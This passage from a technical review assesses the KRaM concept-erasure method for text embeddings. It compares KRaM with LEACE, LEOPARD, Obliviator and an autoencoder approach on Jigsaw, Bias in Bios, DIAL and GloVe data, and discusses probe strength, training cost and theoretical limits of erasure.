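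On UCI Crimes, a blind guess has an error equal to the variable's variance, which the authors do not report. A variable between 0 and 1 can have a variance of at most 0.25, so the probe's error of 0.251 on random vectors is again worse than guessing. RLACE's errors are lower than those on the original data for both the concept and the crime rate. A projection cannot add information, so differences of 0.008 can evidently arise from how the probe trains.

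The rise in the concept error from 0.030 to 0.104 suggests that KRaM made the population share much harder to predict, but it does not show by how much KRaM beat the other methods. KRaM has no advantage over INLP on ΔGDP, as both reached practically zero. INLP also increased the crime error less and had an A_k of 0.90, compared with 0.59 for KRaM. In their slides, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that KRaM retains less of the original information than linear methods and that the loss can be significant.

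### Religion and gender in online comments

The most novel experiment used Jigsaw's online comments, which raters had labeled for toxicity and for the identities mentioned. The authors took GPT-3.5 embeddings of the comments and erased either religion, represented by a vector of six category scores, or gender, represented by a vector of eight that included sexual orientation. They kept only comments with a non-zero score in at least one category, which left about 90,000 for religion and 132,000 for gender. They used a fifth of these for testing.

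KRaM raised the probe's error and lowered ΔGDP for most religious categories. The authors report that the probe's error was up to 76 percent higher than with the best baseline. They do not give the variance of each category's scores, so part of such an increase could again be beyond the error of a blind guess. The authors also improvised the baselines by dividing each coordinate into bins and applying a series of linear projections.

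When the authors erased religion, toxicity accuracy fell from 93.2 to 92.1 percent, and when they erased gender, it fell from 91.9 to 90.1 percent. They call the effect minimal. But most comments are not toxic, so a classifier that labels every comment "not toxic" also has high accuracy. How much erasure hurt toxicity classification depends on how far the accuracies were above that baseline.

The paper doesn't give the share of toxic comments in the Jigsaw data, and other descriptions of the data disagree. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias* (Vaidya, Mai and Ning, 2019) reports that 5.6 percent of comments that mention Christians are toxic, compared with 14.9 percent for Muslims and 10.3 percent for Jews, which averages about 9 percent when weighted by the number of comments. It reports 9.6 percent for comments about men, but *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring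 Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), by Jigsaw's own researchers, gives 15.0 percent. The counts in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) also give 15 percent for comments that mention any identity.

The next table shows what the accuracies mean under each estimate. The gender rows are weighted averages over the gender and sexual-orientation groups in each source. A comment that mentions two groups counts twice, and the authors included comments that only a few raters had linked to an identity, so none of the shares will match their test set exactly.

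| Erased concept | Source of toxic share | Toxic share | Always "not toxic" | Advantage before erasure | Advantage after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | Vaidya and colleagues | 9.0% | 91.0% | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Religion | *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (any identity) | 15.0% | 85.0% | 8.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Gender | Vaidya and colleagues | 10.2% | 89.8% | 2.1 points | 0.3 points |
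| Gender | Borkan and colleagues | 15.9% | 84.1% | 7.8 points | 6.0 points |

Erasing religion therefore removed between an eighth and a half of the classifier's advantage over always giving the same answer. Erasing gender removed between about a quarter and nearly all of it. Sampling error cannot explain the drop for religion, because it is only about 0.2 points with 18,000 test comments. A measure that does not depend on the share of toxic comments, such as AUROC, would show how much of the toxicity signal remained.

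## Tests by other groups: stronger probes, lost information and cost

Saillenfest and Lemberger reimplemented KRaM and compared it with LEACE, FaRM and their own eraser, LEOPARD, on three text datasets. Akbari et al. and Simai et al. later used KRaM as a baseline too. All three groups were proposing rival methods and had more reason to tune those than KRaM, so part of any performance gap may come from KRaM's settings. All three tested only categorical concepts.

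### KRaM beside LEACE and LEOPARD

LEOPARD is an orthogonal projection that keeps r dimensions of the embedding. The user picks r, and a smaller r removes more of both the concept and the other information. Training chooses which dimensions to keep by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy between classes, which is the distance between their means in the feature space of a Gaussian kernel. Unlike KCE, LEOPARD measures this distance on its output vectors, so a distance of zero means that the classes have the same distribution there. LEOPARD has difficulty removing strong linear signals, so Saillenfest and Lemberger also tested a version that applies LEACE first.

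They used the GloVe and DIAL data from the 2023 paper and added Bias in Bios, a set of about 400,000 web biographies, each labelled with a binary gender and one of 28 occupations. They represented the biographies with frozen BERT embeddings.

| Method | GloVe: gender (%) | GloVe: A_k | Bios: gender (%) | Bios: profession (%) | DIAL: race (%) | DIAL: sentiment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 1.00 | 99.4 | 80.0 | 88.0 | 75.8 |
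| Chance | 50.0 | 0.50 | 53.5 | 33.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LEACE | 96.3 | 0.94 | 98.6 | 79.8 | 84.5 | 75.7 |
| FaRM | 52.7 | 0.67 | 58.8 | 55.6 | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| KRaM | 53.7 | 0.62 | 56.4 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| LEACE, then KRaM | 53.1 | 0.64 | 56.2 | 51.8 | 53.0 | 65.8 |
| LEOPARD, rank 150 | 70.3 | 0.81 | 82.1 | 75.5 | 82.8 | 74.9 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, rank 150 | 55.9 | 0.78 | 55.9 | 65.5 | 80.4 | 74.7 |

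(The paper prints 33.3 percent as chance for DIAL sentiment, but the data have two sentiments in equal numbers.)

Another group reproduced KRaM's basic result, with scores on GloVe and DIAL close to those from 2023. LEACE barely reduced task performance, but a nonlinear probe could still recover nearly all of the concept, since LEACE guarantees erasure only against linear probes. KRaM brought the nonlinear probe near chance on all three datasets, though its effect on task performance varied widely. It kept 93 percent of the original above-chance performance in predicting sentiment but only 38 percent in predicting profession.

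The source of the embeddings probably explains part of this. The DIAL vectors have 300 coordinates, and Saillenfest and Lemberger trace them to DeepMoji, an encoder fine-tuned for sentiment, rather than to BERT. That fine-tuning should make sentiment easy to preserve. The BERT vectors had no similar fine-tuning for professions, many of which are also strongly associated with gender.

LEOPARD did better than KRaM on the biographies. When LEACE was applied first and LEOPARD kept 150 of the 768 dimensions, gender accuracy was about the same as for KRaM and profession accuracy was 14 points higher. KRaM did better on DIAL, with lower race accuracy and higher sentiment accuracy. LEOPARD had to shrink the vectors to 15 dimensions to bring race accuracy down to 57.2 percent, and sentiment accuracy was then 70.2 percent. A linear projection can only delete whole directions, so it removes a lot of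 other information when the concept is spread over many of them.

On GloVe, LEOPARD's A_k is clearly higher than KRaM's (0.78 against 0.62), but A_k is based on distances, which gives a projection like LEOPARD an advantage. The WordSim-353 scores were closer, at 0.64 for LEOPARD with LEACE, 0.58 for KRaM and 0.69 for LEACE alone.

Applying LEACE before KRaM made little difference on GloVe and the biographies, but on DIAL it lowered race accuracy by 0.7 points and sentiment accuracy by 8.1. KRaM already removes most of the linear signal, so users have no good reason to combine the two.

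The probes in these experiments were weak. Saillenfest and Lemberger stopped training them after 20 passes over the data (scikit-learn's default limit is 200) and used a tenth of the default learning rate. On GloVe, this allowed at most about 440 weight updates. Longer training might recover more of the concept. The profession and sentiment classifiers had the same limits, so the table may also understate what KRaM preserved.

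Saillenfest and Lemberger also report the minimum description length, roughly the number of bits needed to send the concept labels to someone who has the erased vectors. A higher value normally indicates stronger erasure. On 100,000 biographies, it was 212 kilobits for KRaM and 192 for LEOPARD with LEACE at rank 150. Both are about twice the 100 kilobits needed to send 100,000 binary labels without using the vectors. The excess comes from fitting a probe that barely works, so the difference between the two totals is poor evidence about how much gender information remains.

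### The objection to nearly invertible maps

Saillenfest and Lemberger also object to KRaM's design. They argue that erasure has to destroy information, whereas FaRM and KRaM learn invertible functions that training makes only nearly non-invertible. Anyone who could invert the eraser exactly could recover x and read the concept from it.

This objection doesn't literally apply to KRaM, because ReLU units and layer normalization both discard information. Layer normalization, for example, maps x and 2x to the same vector. A stronger form of the objection is that nothing in KRaM's objective ensures that the discarded information is the concept. Non-invertibility doesn't ensure this either. LEOPARD alone, at rank 150, permanently deletes 618 dimensions of the BERT embeddings and still leaves gender 82.1 percent predictable. Akbari and colleagues give a better requirement, that true erasure must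 make the class distributions match, because a deterministic eraser that only shuffles points between classes may be reversible.

LEOPARD's matching step needs discrete classes, so Saillenfest and Lemberger recommend FaRM or KRaM for continuous concepts. Of these two, only KRaM takes continuous labels without binning. Neither they nor the other two groups tested a continuous concept, so the recommendation is untested in these studies.

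### Obliviator and the best of ten probes

Akbari and colleagues designed Obliviator to reduce the statistical dependence between z and the concept directly. They measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). In principle, one searches for a smooth function of z and a smooth function of the label that vary together, and HSIC adds up the squared covariances over all independent ways of doing so. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, it is zero only if z and the label are independent. The estimate from n examples is

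HSIC = trace(GHKH)/n².

G is the table of similarities between erased vectors, K is the table of similarities between labels, and H subtracts averages.

In the four-point example, reversing the signs of class B in the mixed arrangement leaves KRaM's objective unchanged but raises HSIC from 0 to 0.108 (with the Gaussian kernel exp(−distance²/2) and equal-or-not labels). Minimising HSIC therefore discourages the reversal.

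Obliviator works in rounds. A small network first lowers the HSIC between its output and the concept while keeping the output dependent on the original embedding. A second step finds functions of that output that still reflect the embedding but do not covary with the concept, and passes them to the next round. If the user has labels for a downstream task, a supervised version also preserves dependence on them.

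Akbari and colleagues tested every eraser with ten probes and reported the highest accuracy. Three probes were neural networks with two hidden layers and different random starting weights. The other seven were support vector machines with different Gaussian kernel settings. A support vector machine separates classes by the widest margin in a kernel's feature space. Reporting the best of ten results inflates accuracy slightly by chance, but by far less than the gaps they found.

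With frozen BERT embeddings and no task labels, probes could still predict the erased attribute after the best earlier method was applied. Their accuracy was 12 points above chance on a DIAL task about whether a tweet mentions another user, 9 points above on DIAL sentiment and 8 points above on Bias in Bios. The paper does not name this method and shows KRaM's scores only as points in plots, but KRaM was one of the baselines, so its leakage was at least this large. On Bias in Bios, where chance is 53.7 percent, gender accuracy after KRaM was therefore at least about 62 percent, compared with the 56.4 percent that Saillenfest and Lemberger measured. The two groups trained separate copies of KRaM, so the difference may not be due entirely to the probes.

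Relying on a single type of probe can be badly misleading, as Akbari and colleagues found when they trained a simplified version of their own method, with one network of four hidden layers and no rounds. Neural-network probes performed at chance on its output even though the output still contained the concept, which a support vector machine with a narrow kernel predicted correctly about 80 percent of the time. After the researchers reduced the dimensions of the same output with Obliviator's second step, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine.

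The 80 percent figure comes from a different eraser, so it doesn't directly measure KRaM's leakage. But it matters for the 2023 results because KRaM is also a multilayer network trained in one run, and its authors tested it with a neural-network probe. A user can guard against the same failure by adding support vector machines and repeating the test after dimensionality reduction. Akbari and colleagues also suggest checking whether a flexible probe can fit its own training examples. If it can't, the classes probably overlap, but if it fits them and fails on new ones, the test is less conclusive.

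### Other language models and training time

KRaM's results also changed with the model that produced the embeddings. Akbari and colleagues repeated the biography test with three more language models and found the following:

- On GPT-2 embeddings, KRaM's profession accuracy fell to near chance, as did FaRM's.
- On embeddings from a LLaMA model with one billion parameters, KRaM improved somewhat over BERT but still left gender recoverable.
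- On embeddings from a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters, it erased more gender than on LLaMA but preserved less about professions.

The GPT-2 result is the most worrying, since GPT-2 embeddings have the same 768 dimensions as BERT's and Obliviator performed about equally well on both. Keeping total volume steady evidently did not preserve the information about professions. Different values of λ or a different network might have helped, but users should still measure utility again for each new embedding model.

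Akbari and colleagues also timed training on the biographies:

| Method | Batch size | Seconds per epoch | Total seconds | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaRM | 1,024 | 21.4 | 535 | 96 |
| FaRM | 4,096 | 13.2 | 331 | 305 |
| KRaM | 1,024 | 65.6 | 3,279 | 77 |
| KRaM | 4,096 | 45.8 | 2,290 | 479 |

With the larger batch, KRaM took about seven times as long as FaRM. The totals imply 50 passes over the data for KRaM and 25 for FaRM, so with 25 passes KRaM would have taken about 3.5 times as long. Computing the n × n determinant may explain part of the remaining gap, but it cannot dominate KRaM's running time at these batch sizes. The computation grows with the cube of the batch size, so if it dominated, a fourfold larger batch would make each epoch take about 16 times as long, whereas the measured time went down.

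Obliviator took 483 seconds to reduce gender prediction to chance on frozen BERT embeddings without task labels, but it used about 8 gigabytes of memory. Timings from different papers are hard to compare. Simai and colleagues report about 1,506 seconds for 15 rounds of Obliviator on similar data, on a newer graphics card. KRaM's 38 minutes of training is needed only once per eraser, which is modest for a user who trains a single one, but the time adds up in a search over λ, σ and the number of layers.

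### An autoencoder that receives the concept separately

Simai and colleagues preserve information differently, by training an encoder that turns x into z and a decoder that reconstructs x from z and the concept label. When the concept is gender in biographies, the decoder is given the gender, so z can omit it without harming the reconstruction but must carry everything else. A second loss term penalises the HSIC between z and the concept. Erasure requires only the encoder, but a user can also convert an embedding from one concept value to another by giving the decoder a different label.

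They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the concept, no other deterministic eraser whose output is independent of the concept retains more information about x. The proof assumes that x arises from the concept and an independent remainder. Training may not reach this ideal result.

On BERT embeddings of the biographies, their method retained about 74 percent profession accuracy at about 56 percent gender accuracy. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator retained 56 percent profession accuracy without task labels and 61 percent with them. The probe was a network with five hidden layers, and they kept the best of three runs. KRaM again appears only as a point in the plots. They write that the remaining baselines, which include KRaM, either lost substantially more profession accuracy or leaked considerably more gender information.

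Simai and colleagues also tested independence without a classifier. They used a permutation test, which compares the HSIC of the real data with its values after the labels are randomly reassigned. They ran it at the 5 percent level on 20 separate samples of held-out tweets, so independent data should fail about once. For the DIAL task about mentions, their erased embeddings failed in none of the samples of 1,000 tweets, 4 of those with 2,000 and 13 of those with 5,000. A small dependence therefore remained, even though the method was built to remove it. The same test would work on KRaM's output and would be more informative than another classifier accuracy close to 50 percent.

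### How much loss is unavoidable

Four of KRaM's five authors took up this question with colleagues in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025). They measure retained information by the mutual information I(Z;X), the number of bits that z reveals about x. Because f sees only x, z contains nothing about the concept A that x does not. If z is also independent of A, then

I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|A) ≤ H(X|A).

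H(X|A) is the uncertainty about x that remains once the concept is known. A representation that retains more information about x than this must leak at least the difference in information about the concept.

The limit allows perfect erasure to keep most of the information that identifies a word. The GloVe dataset has 21,996 words in three gender groups of equal size. If all words are equally likely, identifying one takes 14.4 bits, and identifying it within a known group takes 12.8. Perfect erasure therefore needs to remove only the 1.6 bits that specify the group.

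To derive erasers that reach the limit, the authors assume that there are finitely many possible embeddings, that none occurs in two groups, and that the groups' distributions are identical up to relabelling. Their eraser matches each embedding in one group with an equally likely one in every other group and gives them all the same output. If all embeddings are equally likely, any matching will do, so "nurse" could share a vector with "plumber". This preserves the maximum number of bits but not necessarily meaning or neighbourhoods, so the bound is a poor guide to how well a downstream classifier can do.

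*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* reports that, on artificial three-dimensional data, KRaM and FaRM removed the concept well but collapsed the points into a small region. The low dimension may partly explain the collapse, because layer normalization fixes the average and length of each output vector, which in three dimensions confines the vectors to a circle. In 768 dimensions, the same conditions are a minor restriction. On GloVe and on 3,072-dimensional OpenAI text embeddings, the paper's new eraser leaked less than KRaM and retained a similar amount of information, as measured by how well a network could reconstruct the original embeddings.

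Some loss of accuracy on a task is unavoidable when the task is related to the erased concept. Suppose 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women in a balanced dataset are doctors, and everyone else is a nurse. Predictions that are independent of gender must label the same share of men and women as doctors. Whatever that share is, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 20 percent, so overall accuracy cannot exceed 90 percent.

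The biographies have a similar association, but it cannot explain most of the accuracy KRaM lost. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that profession accuracy fell from 80.0 to 51.4 percent, while Simai and colleagues kept it at about 74 percent with the same kind of BERT embeddings and a similar gender accuracy. This suggests about 22 of the 29 lost points were avoidable at this level of leakage. The estimate is rough because the two groups used different data splits and Saillenfest and Lemberger trained their profession classifier only briefly.
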